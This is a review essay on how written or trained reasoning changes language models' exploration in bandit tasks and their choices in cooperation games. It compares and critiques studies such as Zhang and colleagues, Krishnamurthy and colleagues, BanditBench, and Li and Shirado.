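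The results from reasoning models add some support. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the most useful comparison because the researchers could run the same model with thinking on and off. With thinking off, its β was 0.15 and its φ was 0.36. With thinking on, they rose to 0.45 and 1.10, almost exactly the human values, though this φ estimate was less precise than the others in the study. o3-mini's φ rose from 1.20 at its low reasoning setting to 2.56 at its high one, and DeepSeek-R1's was 3.61. More reasoning generally goes with a larger uncertainty bonus, whether the reasoning comes from a prompt or from training, but the bonus can exceed the human level.

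φ also varies more across people than across repeated runs of one language model. Its standard deviation across the 45 participants is 0.85; some strongly sought out uncertain machines and others avoided them. Across runs of one model answering directly, the standard deviation is less than 0.1. Thinking out loud raised it to 0.26 for Gemini and 0.50 for DeepSeek, and left it at 0.09 for GPT. A researcher who used Gemini to stand in for a group of participants would get a similar average but far too little variation.

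Both prompts also open by telling the model that it is "a real human agent". This line can't by itself explain the difference between their results, but it could make the difference larger, because a model that writes a paragraph has more room to reason as it thinks a person would than one that answers with a single digit. The resemblance to people may therefore come partly from this instruction. Running both prompts again without the line would be an easy way to find out.

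### Why more exploration can cost reward over ten rounds

Gemini and DeepSeek lost more reward in the two-machine game when they thought out loud, though one might expect them to lose less if it made them explore more deliberately. The table gives the average regret at the end of each game.

| Model | Two machines, direct answer | Two machines, thinking out loud | Four machines, direct answer | Four machines, thinking out loud |
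|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 12.7 | 3,599 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.0 | 15.7 | 3,686 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 3,089 | 1,678 |

People averaged 11.3 in the two-machine game and 1,509 in the four-machine game. UCB averaged 14.7 and 2,308.

The rises for Gemini and DeepSeek are about six times their standard errors, so they are not due to chance. GPT's improvement in the two-machine game is small enough to be noise.

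A player has little to gain from exploring in such a short game. The true averages of the two machines differ by about 11 points in a typical game. Trying each machine once therefore adds about 11 points of regret, since one of the two turns must go to the worse machine. The direct-answer versions of Gemini and DeepSeek had about that much regret in total. Had they tried both machines in every game, they could have made almost no later mistakes, so they probably skipped the second machine in some games after a high payout from the first. This can be a good policy. An untried machine has an expected payout of 0, so a player who has just received 20 points from the first machine gives up a lot by trying the other, and has at most eight more rounds to use what they learn.

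An increase of 5 or 6 points is roughly the loss from playing the worse machine for one extra turn every two games. This is a small change in behaviour, but the models can't make up the loss in the time available. What a player learns in round 9 can improve only the choice in round 10, which is the last.

Thinking out loud barely changed how often the models chose the better-looking machine. Gemini chose it in 91% of rounds under both prompts, and DeepSeek in 91% without a trace and 90% with one. The fitted φ reflects which machine they chose in the other rounds. It is also an average over the whole game, since the equation has no term for the number of rounds left. So the fits can't show whether the models explored only in the early rounds, when it can help, or also near the end. Fitting φ separately to early and late rounds would help to answer this.

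Directed exploration does not have to raise regret, even in ten rounds. People had a clearly positive φ and about the same regret as the direct-answer models. They also had a higher β than any of the non-reasoning models, meaning they made fewer random choices. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had less regret with thinking on (15.7) than off (19.7), even though its φ was higher, presumably because its choices had been so erratic with thinking off. Regret depends on the whole mix of choice habits, so φ alone does not determine it.

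### The four-machine game

Thinking out loud helped much more in the long game. Regret fell by more than half for Gemini and by nearly half for DeepSeek, which brought both close to the human figure, and by about a third for GPT. GPT's reduction is the least certain of the three, at a little over twice its standard error with only 15 runs per condition.

The fitted values are harder to understand. Every language model has a strongly negative φ in this game, with or without a trace, while people have a positive one.

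| Player | β | φ | β × φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 0.094 | −7.98 | −0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.044 | −10.46 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | 0.082 | −6.06 | −0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 0.096 | −2.76 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 0.137 | −4.42 | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.092 | −3.46 | −0.32 |
| People | 0.168 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
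| UCB | 0.057 | −9.98 | −0.57 |

All three models avoided uncertain machines less when they thought out loud, and by similar amounts, as measured by β × φ, the pull of uncertainty on the choice. GPT's φ became more negative, which on its own would suggest less directed exploration. But φ is measured in points of payout, and GPT's β halved, so points of any kind had less effect on its choices.

Taken at face value, the negative values mean that the models avoid machines they haven't played recently, and the direct-answer models do seem to have done this. An equation that used only the estimated payouts gave GPT's direct answers a typical probability of 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Adding uncertainty raised it to 0.94, so GPT's familiarity with the machines predicts its direct answers much better than the estimated payouts do. This fits a player that sticks with one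 machine while the payouts of the others drift upwards.

GPT's choices became less predictable when it thought out loud, with the full equation giving them a typical probability of 0.73. This probability fell from 0.90 to 0.64 for Gemini and from 0.90 to 0.68 for DeepSeek. People's choices were even less predictable, at 0.54. Together with the fall in regret, this suggests that writing out their thinking led the models to leave a machine that was no longer the best. This conclusion doesn't depend on how φ is interpreted.

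Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models struggle to match people's adaptability in this game, "particularly in effective directed exploration". The sign of φ matters for that conclusion, and the last row of the table is a problem for it. UCB, whose built-in uncertainty bonus makes it a nearly pure case of directed exploration, has a fitted φ of −9.98.

The explanation is probably that UCB and the Kalman filter measure uncertainty differently. UCB's measure depends on how often a machine has been played and how much its payouts varied, and it ignores drift. The Kalman filter's uncertainty about a machine grows the longer the machine goes unplayed. In the study's version of UCB, a machine with a single payout gets a bonus of 2 × √(2 log f(t)), which never exceeds about 8.6 points in 300 rounds. If that machine's only payout was 30 and some other machine always averages more than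 39, UCB will never play the first machine again. Under the filter, the abandoned machine soon becomes one of the most uncertain of the four, so UCB appears to strongly avoid uncertainty.

A language model could produce a negative φ in the same way. If a model compared plain averages of past payouts over 300 rounds, as the sample traces do in the short game, and favored machines it had tried only a few times, it would be doing directed exploration based on its own count of tries. Under the filter's measure of uncertainty, the same choices would count as avoiding uncertainty. The negative φ is therefore decent evidence about which machines the models chose, but weak evidence that they ignored what they didn't know.

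Perseveration could also be distorting φ. A player who tends to repeat old choices will leave some machines alone for long periods, and the filter treats those machines as uncertain. This is why Chakroun and colleagues added ρ to the equation. In Zhang and colleagues' fits to the same people, including ρ raised φ from 0.16 to 0.88. But ρ covers only the previous choice. In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) found that people and small neural networks trained on this game also tend to repeat choices from further back, and that the networks do so more strongly. If language models have a similar habit, SM-3 can only account for it through φ. Fitting an equation that includes earlier choices would test this, and Zhang and colleagues have published the code needed to start.

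The best of Tuzsus and colleagues' networks played as well as people did but showed no positive uncertainty bonus. Gemini's human-level regret when thinking out loud is therefore consistent with its negative φ. A player can do well in this game by leaving a machine when its payouts fall, without ever seeking out a machine because it is unfamiliar.

### How far the authors' checks reach

Zhang and colleagues anticipated some of these doubts. They give a mathematical condition under which only one set of parameter values fits a given pattern of choice probabilities, and argue that both games satisfy it. They also report parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate players with known parameter values, fit the equation to the simulated choices, and check whether the fitted values match the known ones. These checks show that the fitting procedure works on players who follow the equation,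 but nobody knows whether language models do. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* calls successful recovery "a best-case scenario" because the true process is likely to be more complex than the model of it.

The misspecification tests are more informative because they use players that follow a different rule from the fitted model. Zhang and colleagues simulated epsilon-greedy and UCB players in a two-machine game of 300 rounds and fitted SM-3 to their choices. As they raised epsilon from 0 to 0.9, making the player more random, β fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.01. So β tracks random exploration even when the player's randomness comes from a different rule.

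The results for φ are less reassuring. Epsilon-greedy ignores uncertainty, so its φ should ideally be zero throughout. Instead φ was 3.3 with epsilon at 0, −4.5 at 0.1, and then rose to 27 at 0.9, so a positive φ can evidently arise without an uncertainty bonus. This probably weakens the results for Gemini and DeepSeek only slightly. The positive values in these simulations came either with a very low β (below 0.05) or, when epsilon was 0, with a ρ of 12.5, whereas Gemini and DeepSeek had a β of about 0.3 and a ρ of about 2. And in the ten-round game itself, φ was positive for UCB and negative for the two algorithms without an uncertainty bonus.

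For UCB, the fitted φ was positive at every bonus strength the researchers tried, which supports their reading of its sign. But when they strengthened the bonus by multiplying the term under the square root by 1, 2, 4 and 8, φ went from 1.8 to 1.3 to 0.7 and then back up to 0.9, so giving uncertainty more weight mostly lowered φ. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from DeepSeek's φ of 2.55 that it does more than twice as much directed exploration as people do.

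All of these simulations used two machines with fixed averages, so they don't cover the drifting game, where UCB's φ has the wrong sign. For that game, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms "also fail to engage in effective exploration". That may well be true of the algorithms' regret, but it leaves open whether φ can identify directed exploration there. The appendix also contains two different fits for epsilon-greedy in the four-machine game, with φ at −0.84 in one table and −7.77 in another.

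A fitted β could partly reflect temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks each token. Temperature may also affect the two prompts differently, because the randomness acts on little more than the digit in a bare answer but on every word in a trace, and any of those words might change the conclusion. To check this, the researchers reran the three non-reasoning models at high and low temperatures in March 2026. By then DeepSeek's service had moved from the March 2025 release of V3 to V3.2, so they treat these runs as a robustness check, not a replication, and compare results only within each set of runs. Varying the temperature can help separate the model's own variability from the software's, but it can't show whether the Kalman filter measures uncertainty the way a language model does.

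## Experiments on how well models explore when they write out reasoning

In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini and DeepSeek earned less reward over ten rounds when they thought out loud, but more over 300. Other researchers have compared models with and without written reasoning in bandit tasks and found results just as mixed. Most of them asked for reasoning "step by step", so their experiments bear more on written reasoning in general than on the looser instruction to think out loud.

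### Reasoning before the choice in the Horizon task

One of the earliest of these experiments, by Binz and Schulz in 2023, did not let the model write out reasoning before it chose. They tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on the Horizon task, a two-machine bandit from psychology. The player first sees the payouts from four choices made for them, either two from each machine or three from one and one from the other. They then make either one or six choices of their own. People tend to exploit when they have one choice, and to explore first and exploit later when they have six.

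The prompt listed the four payouts, asked which machine the model chose, and began the answer with the word "Machine", so the next token had to be the choice. In this setup, the model did not show the human pattern.

Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, repeated the experiment with text-davinci-002 and two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. They varied the temperature and added two prompts. One let the model reason first and name its machine at the end. The other began the answer with "Thinking step by step I choose Machine", which mentions reasoning but still forces the model to choose in the next token.

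The two later models had lower regret when they wrote out their reasoning than with the original prompt, and higher regret when the prompt only mentioned reasoning. The comparison excludes text-davinci-002 because it failed to state a choice after reasoning. So the benefit came from the text the models wrote before choosing, not from a reminder to think carefully.

Loya and colleagues also conclude that simple changes to the prompt produce a human-like trade-off between exploring and exploiting, but their evidence for this is weaker. They rely on regret falling over the six choices, which can also happen when a player never explores on purpose, because more payouts come in. They also compared the prompts at whichever temperature gave each model the steepest fall in regret.

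Hints changed the results even more than reasoning did. When the prompt told gpt-3.5-turbo to compare average payouts and supplied the calculations, its regret dropped below the human level. When the prompt told it to pick the machine with fewer payouts, the model did much worse than random choice. This is odd because a player who always picks the less-tried machine, regardless of how much it pays, should do about as well as one who picks at random. The researchers do not state how many games they ran, so it is hard to judge whether this result was due to chance.

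### A grid of 32 prompts

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison. Their main game has five buttons and lasts 100 rounds. Each press gives a reward of 1 or 0. The best button has a 60% chance of giving a 1 and the others have a 40% chance, so a player needs many presses to tell them apart. An easier game has four buttons, one with a 75% chance and the others with a 25% chance.

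They built their prompts from five choices with two options each, which gives 32 designs:

- **Scenario.** The model presses buttons or picks advertisements to show to users.
- **Framing.** The prompt is neutral or hints at the need to explore. In the buttons version, the hint is "You are a bandit algorithm".
- **History.** The model sees a raw list of past choices and rewards, or a summary with the number of presses and the average reward for each button.
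- **Answer.** The model names one option or gives a probability for each.
- **Reasoning.** The prompt demands an immediate answer "with no text explanation", or it says "Let's think step by step to make sure we make a good choice."

The last of these is a step-by-step prompt that also states a goal. GPT-4 often didn't follow it when it appeared only in the system message, so the researchers made a "reinforced" version that repeats the sentence at the end of the user's message.

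Total reward is a noisy measure over 100 rounds, so the experiments tracked two signs of failure instead. In a suffix failure, the model never picks the best button after some point in the game. It can't recover by playing longer in the same way, because it gets no new evidence about that button. In a uniform-like failure, the model keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often and never settles on the good ones. The measure for this is the least-pressed button's share of rounds multiplied by the number of buttons, so 1 means perfectly even play.

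The table shows GPT-4's results in the main game, with ten games per prompt. A "greedy" choice takes a button with the highest average so far.

| Prompt or algorithm | Games with no best-button press in the second half | Evenness | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt (neutral, raw history, no reasoning) | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic prompt plus reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic prompt plus summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
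| Basic prompt plus hint | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| Hint, summary and reinforced reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |
| Hint, summary, reasoning and probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Always greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |

Only the prompt that combined a hint, a summary and reinforced reasoning avoided both failures. No prompt worked for GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

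The researchers then ran 40 longer games of 200 rounds with the successful prompt, and 40 with the same prompt but a raw history in place of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in one game with the summary (3%) and five without it (12%). They conclude that the summary is essential, which is plausible, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the summary made no difference.

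The successful prompt didn't win more points either. On a scale where 0 means pressing only the poorer buttons and 1 means always pressing the best, its median reward was 0.54, compared with 0.65 with the raw history and 0.60 for an always-greedy player. But it did keep trying the best button in nearly every game, which matters more in longer games. When the researchers ran the basic prompt for 500 rounds, more than 60% of the games ended in suffix failure, and the prompt's reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

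The GPT-4 experiments also did not test the hint and summary without reasoning, the comparison that would best isolate the effect of reasoning. The nearest substitute is the ordinary reasoning prompt, which GPT-4 did not reliably follow. Greedy choices fell from 93% with that prompt to 69% with the reinforced version. This drop is better evidence than the count of suffix failures because it draws on about a thousand choices per prompt instead of ten games.

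### What a summary of the history supplies

Suppose that after 40 rounds a player has pressed blue 22 times with an average reward of 0.50, and green 3 times with an average of 0.33. The version of UCB in this study adds a bonus of √(1/n) to each button's average, where n is the number of times that button has been pressed. Blue scores 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71 and green scores 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91, so UCB presses green.

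A summary gives the model all four of those numbers. With a raw list, the model has to use its trace to pick out the 22 blue lines among 40, count them, add up their rewards and divide, then do the same for every other button. It has to repeat this work each round because its earlier traces don't stay in the prompt. One miscount can change which button looks best.

A summary alone doesn't prompt the model to explore, though. When GPT-4 had the summary but neither a hint nor a request for reasoning, it made the greedy choice 99% of the time and seems not to have used the press counts it was given.

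If a trace does some of the same work as a summary, reasoning should help more when the history is raw. The GPT-3.5 results, which cover the grid much more fully, allow a check. They include 12 pairs of prompts for each game and scenario that differ only in whether they ask for reasoning, with 20 games per prompt. Averaging over the pairs gives these figures:

| Game | Suffix failures, no reasoning | Suffix failures, reasoning | Median reward, no reasoning | Median reward, reasoning |
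|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, buttons | 31% | 28% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Easy, advertisements | 44% | 36% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Hard, buttons | 35% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Hard, advertisements | 62% | 59% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In the easy games, reasoning raised the median reward from 0.25 to 0.62 with a raw history, but only from 0.32 to 0.44 with a summary. The smaller gain with a summary is consistent with much of the benefit coming from working out the averages.

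Reasoning barely helped GPT-3.5 in the hard games. With the buttons, its greedy choices rose from 52% to 69%, and its suffix failures also rose. A player who carefully works out each button's average and always picks the highest will do well when one button is clearly better. But when the buttons are close, a few unlucky presses can make the best one look bad, and the player won't return to it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues report a similar finding from Park and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same hard game. Park and colleagues prompted the models to reason and to give a probability for each option, and presented past payouts with importance weighting, which scales up the payouts of options the player was unlikely to pick. Both models succeeded with the weighting and failed without it, even though they were still prompted to reason. So for models of that generation, written reasoning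 was not enough unless someone had processed the history first.

A summary also has to suit the game. In Zhang and colleagues' four-machine game, where the payouts drift, an average over all past rounds would mix recent payouts with ones from 200 rounds earlier. A model that relied on that average could stay too long with a machine that used to pay well.

### Model size and the number of options

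*EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of summaries in 16 bandit games, with 30 runs of each. Its benchmark, BanditBench, varies the number of options (5 or 20), the kind of reward, the difficulty, and whether the options have meaningless names such as "Video AA" or descriptive ones such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". Each model's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward.

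| Model | Raw history | Summary | Summary plus calculated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 7.6 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 9B | 10.5 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5 | 60.0 | 59.6 |

The summary helped the two larger models and made Gemma 9B worse. For the last column, the prompt also included UCB's exploration bonus, already calculated, so the model only had to add two numbers for each option and pick the largest total. Even then, no model came close to UCB's score of 90.6.

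Compared with a raw history, this support raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's win rate from 21.9% to 37.9% with 20 options, but lowered it from 33.6% to 26.6% with five.

Nie and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without reasoning. Their sample raw-history prompts tell the model to answer with "NO TEXT EXPLANATION", but their sample prompts with the calculated bonus do not. Part of the difference between the two conditions could therefore come from reasoning that the models wrote out in the bonus condition.

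With summaries, Gemini 1.5 Pro tried enough options but then failed to settle on the best one. It spread its early choices almost as evenly as UCB did, but over 1,000 rounds it picked the best option only 23.5% of the time, against 65.0% for UCB.

*TextBandit* tested four small open models on 500 games of 25 rounds each, in which the only feedback was whether they had earned a token. Qwen3-4B chose the best machine 89.2% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-8B chose it only 37.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to overthinking, but the experiment can't test that explanation because no condition allowed written reasoning. This limits what the results show about the effect of model size.

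The scores are also doubtful. Qwen3-4B's reported total reward is 11,150 tokens from 12,500 choices, or 89.2%, although the better machine in the two-machine game pays only 65% of the time. The reward column seems to count choices of the best machine instead of tokens won. Random choice picked the best machine only 31.8% of the time, but with two machines it should do so half the time. The 31.8% figure would fit an average over games with two, three, four and five machines.

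### Exploiting without having to explore

A model can fail at a bandit task because it doesn't explore, or because it can't tell from the evidence which option is best. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested the second possibility alone in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* They showed models a list of past rewards for five options and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories or when the top two averages were close. This helps explain why models failed the full game when given raw histories. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, made no mistakes.

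They also used contextual bandits, in which the best option depends on a situation that changes each round, here a pair of numbers on a screen. A history of 4,000 rounds was too long for GPT-4's prompt, so the researchers shortened it, for example by keeping only the rounds most similar to the current one. GPT-4 then chose correctly about 80–90% of the time without written reasoning and about 60–85% with it. Exploring had no benefit in this task, so useful exploration can't explain the drop. Perhaps GPT-4 made errors when it wrote out calculations on noisy numbers, and would have done better by answering directly from similar cases.

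Giving GPT-4 a tool to run code improved its choices on a smaller version of this task. With the tool, it beat even GPT-5.2, but the experiment cost about $70 and took over six hours. On a harder task described in words, GPT-4o did worse with the tool than under any other condition.

Newer models still benefit from a well-chosen history. On a film-recommendation task adapted from BanditBench, with ratings out of 5, GPT-5-nano averaged 2.73 with the full history and 3.86 with only the ten most similar cases. GPT-5.2's average rose from 3.46 to 3.83. Replacing the history with averages over ten clusters of users lowered both scores, so a shorter history helps only if it keeps the right information. A simple linear regression scored 4.06, better than either model under any of these conditions.

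Harris and Slivkins found language models more useful for exploring in a different way, by suggesting a few good candidates from a large set. When models picked ten films from a list of 1,682 for a standard bandit algorithm to try, the algorithm got more reward than with ten random films. This relies on the models' knowledge of films, and the researchers did not vary written reasoning in this experiment.

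### Newer models in 2026

Newer models have little trouble with the arithmetic that GPT-4 got wrong. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a three-option bandit, using a prompt adapted from Krishnamurthy and colleagues' successful one. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran in their thinking modes, and OLMo-3.1-32B, which has no such mode in the version tested, received a chain-of-thought prompt. Each condition had ten runs.

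Regret runs from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). With meaningless labels and payouts that never varied, Qwen scored 0.15 to 0.16 and Gemini 0.15, the same as UCB. OLMo scored 0.29 to 0.47. A score of 0.15 requires only a simple strategy, since a player in a ten-round game would get it by trying each option once and then staying with the best. When payouts don't vary, one try is enough to learn everything about an option. OLMo often failed to follow even this strategy, but it is a different model from the other two, so its higher regret doesn't show that prompted reasoning is worse than trained reasoning.

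Misleading labels increased regret far more. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story in the prompt, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00. A score of 1.00 means that OLMo chose the worst option in every round of every run. Gemini's regret was lower, at 0.17 to 0.27. Austin and colleagues didn't test the models without reasoning, so they can't say whether reasoning limited the increase, but it clearly didn't prevent it. Most bandit studies label the machines with plain numbers, which avoids this problem but may make the models look like better explorers than they would be with real products or films.

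*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) directly compares reasoning modes, though on search tasks rather than bandits. In the first task, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at 36 or 48 places. The curve has many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In the second, the model explores a tree in which some branches offer good rewards early and then stop improving. In the third, it tries to set true-or-false variables to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible.

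Qwen3-8B, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini each did these tasks both normally and in a reasoning mode, across seven combinations of task and number of queries. The reasoning mode scored lower in 14 of the 21 comparisons, including all seven for GPT-5-mini. On the hidden curve with 36 queries, for example, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 0.85 to 0.61, where 1 is the best possible. Simple programs a few lines long beat every model in every condition.

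The answers in these searches contain no noise, so there is nothing to average. The models failed because they settled early on a decent result and kept searching close to it. Being able to calculate well therefore doesn't guarantee exploration. Periodically replacing the full history with a summary improved the results here too, even though the summary contained no averages. JafariRaviz and colleagues suggest that the summary preserves the key discoveries and reduces the problems that come with long prompts.

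### Why the experiments disagree

Reasoning can increase or decrease exploration depending on how a model plays without it, which explains much of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 with a raw history often made choices unrelated to the averages, and reasoning made it greedier. GPT-4 with a summary and a hint was already greedy, and it explored more when it reliably wrote out its reasoning.

Whether the change helps then depends on the length of the game. In the Horizon task, reasoning lowered regret over at most six choices, while in Zhang and colleagues' ten-round game, thinking out loud raised it for two of three models. Both games have two machines and show a raw history, but players of the Horizon task start with payouts from both machines, so a model can gain just by comparing them correctly. In the ten-round game, the player starts with no payouts and has to use a round to see each one. The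 models are also about two years apart, and the newer ones had less to gain from help with averages.

More options make both parts of the task harder. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 quickly found the better of two options that differed by 60 percentage points, with a prompt similar to the one that failed on five buttons. In the two-option test, a greedy player is unlikely to stay with the worse option for long, but with five buttons that pay out at similar rates, it can easily abandon the best one after two or three bad payouts and never notice the mistake.

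The format of the history matters most for models that calculate badly, which included nearly every non-reasoning model in 2023 and 2024. For these models, written reasoning was partly a substitute for a summary of the history. If a model can keep track of the average rewards of five options without help, any remaining effect of written reasoning must come from something else, such as taking into account that an option has hardly been tried or that many rounds remain. Giving such a model the same summary with and without written reasoning, in games of 10 and 300 rounds, would test this.

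## Experiments on risk, cooperation and judgement

In a bandit task, regret shows whether a change in behaviour helped or hurt. Many decisions, such as whether to share money with strangers or accept a gamble, have no such score because they depend on what the chooser wants. A prompt that changes such a decision hasn't necessarily made it better or worse.

### Written steps in a cooperation game

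The clearest case comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which used a public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a group project, which doubles all contributions and splits the total equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so keeping them leaves the player 50 points better off, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

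GPT-4o played a single round of this game 100 times under each condition. With the plain prompt, it contributed in 96% of games. When it had to list reasoning steps before choosing, the rate dropped sharply at five or six steps and was 33% at 15 steps. In a second experiment, the researchers let the model answer, then told it to "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut the contribution rate by 58% relative to the first answers.

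Li and Shirado outline one of the five-step traces. The model clarifies the objective, works through the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compares them, then considers uncertainty and ensures its self-interest. The prompt describes the rules and adds that everything else, including "preferable strategies", is uncertain. It does not tell the model to earn as much as possible for itself, so the model supplied that selfish goal while writing the trace, and the goal makes keeping the points the better choice.

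GPT-4o keeps its points in 67 of 100 games when asked to write a 15-step trace first, and in 4 of 100 without one. However the two sets of games are paired, at least 63 of those 67 traces are matched with a game in which the model answered directly and contributed. The traces may accurately explain the choices the model makes after deliberating, but they can't explain why it nearly always contributes when it answers directly.

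The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The reasoning replies had to follow a structured data format with an exact number of steps, and the researchers re-prompted the model until the number was right. The plain replies had no set format. This difference can't easily explain the whole drop, since contributions also fell as the number of steps rose within the structured format. Still, 15 steps is a lot for such a small question. A looser invitation to think out loud might produce two or three sentences, and this experiment doesn't show whether those would have the same effect. The reflection prompt has a different problem, because asking for a second answer can imply that the first one was wrong.

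Li and Shirado also used several games to compare models with and without trained reasoning. The table gives the number of cooperative choices out of 100. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double.

| Models compared | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning |
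|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

Claude changed least, and it is the only one of the four where the same model was tested with reasoning switched off and on. The large gaps in the first two rows could partly reflect other differences in how developers trained the two models in each row. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, but Claude's results suggest that this isn't true of all reasoning models.

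DeepSeek-V3 is an exception in the other direction because it rarely cooperated even without trained reasoning. The plain prompts did not forbid an explanation, so DeepSeek-V3 may have reasoned in its ordinary replies, as Ariel and colleagues found many models do on mathematics problems. If so, its row compares two kinds of written reasoning.

Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models cooperative by default, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first idea fits three of the four rows. The second seems unlikely, since Wei and colleagues developed chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic and similar problems. A model asked for steps may simply calculate a single player's payoff because that is the easiest thing in the prompt to calculate.

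Neither the selfish choice nor the generous one should be called an error. In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o players gained an average total of 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000, while groups of four o1 players gained 740. But in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and receiving a share of GPT-4o's contributions.

### Predicting the other player before choosing

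A different kind of written thinking slightly increased cooperation. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play ten-round games against programs, other models and people. In one game, the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose football or ballet and score only if they choose the same. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. People often solve this by taking turns.

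Against a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so the players matched in only half of them. According to the 2023 preprint, GPT-4 gave single-token answers at temperature 0, which left no room for written reasoning. When asked only to predict the program's next move, it got the pattern right from round 5 onwards. GPT-4 could therefore work out the alternation from the history in the prompt, but it did not use it when choosing its own moves directly.

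The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call "social chain-of-thought". GPT-4 started taking turns in round 5, and the players' choices matched in 8 of the 10 rounds. Under the game's payoffs, GPT-4 scores 71 points instead of 50.

The researchers also tested the method with 195 people, each of whom played the Battle of the Sexes and a prisoner's dilemma against either plain GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated with the predicting version more often and scored higher on average (by 0.74 in a regression, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and people's scores did not detectably change. People were also more likely to mistake the predicting version for a human.

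Writing before choosing made GPT-4o less cooperative in one study and GPT-4 slightly more cooperative in another. The games differ too much for a strict comparison, but their structure explains part of the contrast. In the single-round public goods game, a selfish player gains nothing by predicting what the others will do, because keeping the points yields 50 more whatever they choose. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best choice depends entirely on what the other player does.

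The prompts also told the models what to think about. Asking for a prediction directs a model's attention to the other player, much as the hint in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit prompt directed GPT-4 towards exploring. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests of social reasoning in language models, uses a similar two-stage prompt. Its second question asks which option is "best to choose for you", which also gives the model a goal. A model that is only invited to think out loud is given no topic or goal, so it might or might not make a prediction on its own.

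Even without written reasoning, extra information in the prompt could change GPT-4's strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, it normally never cooperated again after the other player defected once, but it returned to cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Its strategy is therefore better described as a response to a particular prompt than as a fixed trait.

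### A change of strategy with no change in reward

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) uses seven psychology experiments to measure both how a player makes decisions and how well it performs. The researchers had 35 models answer directly, usually with a single token. On two of the measures, they also tested two reasoning prompts with five models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2).

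One was a step-by-step prompt that begins "First break down the problem into smaller steps". The self-directed learning study also used this wording. The other prompt, called "take a step back", is an instruction to first "Abstract the key concepts and principles relevant to this question" and then reason from them.

The first measure has a right answer. In one example, a wheel of fortune selects urn F with probability 0.6 and urn J with probability 0.4. Urn F holds 8 red balls and 2 blue, and urn J holds 2 red and 8 blue. Someone draws a red ball, and the model must give the probability that it came from urn F:

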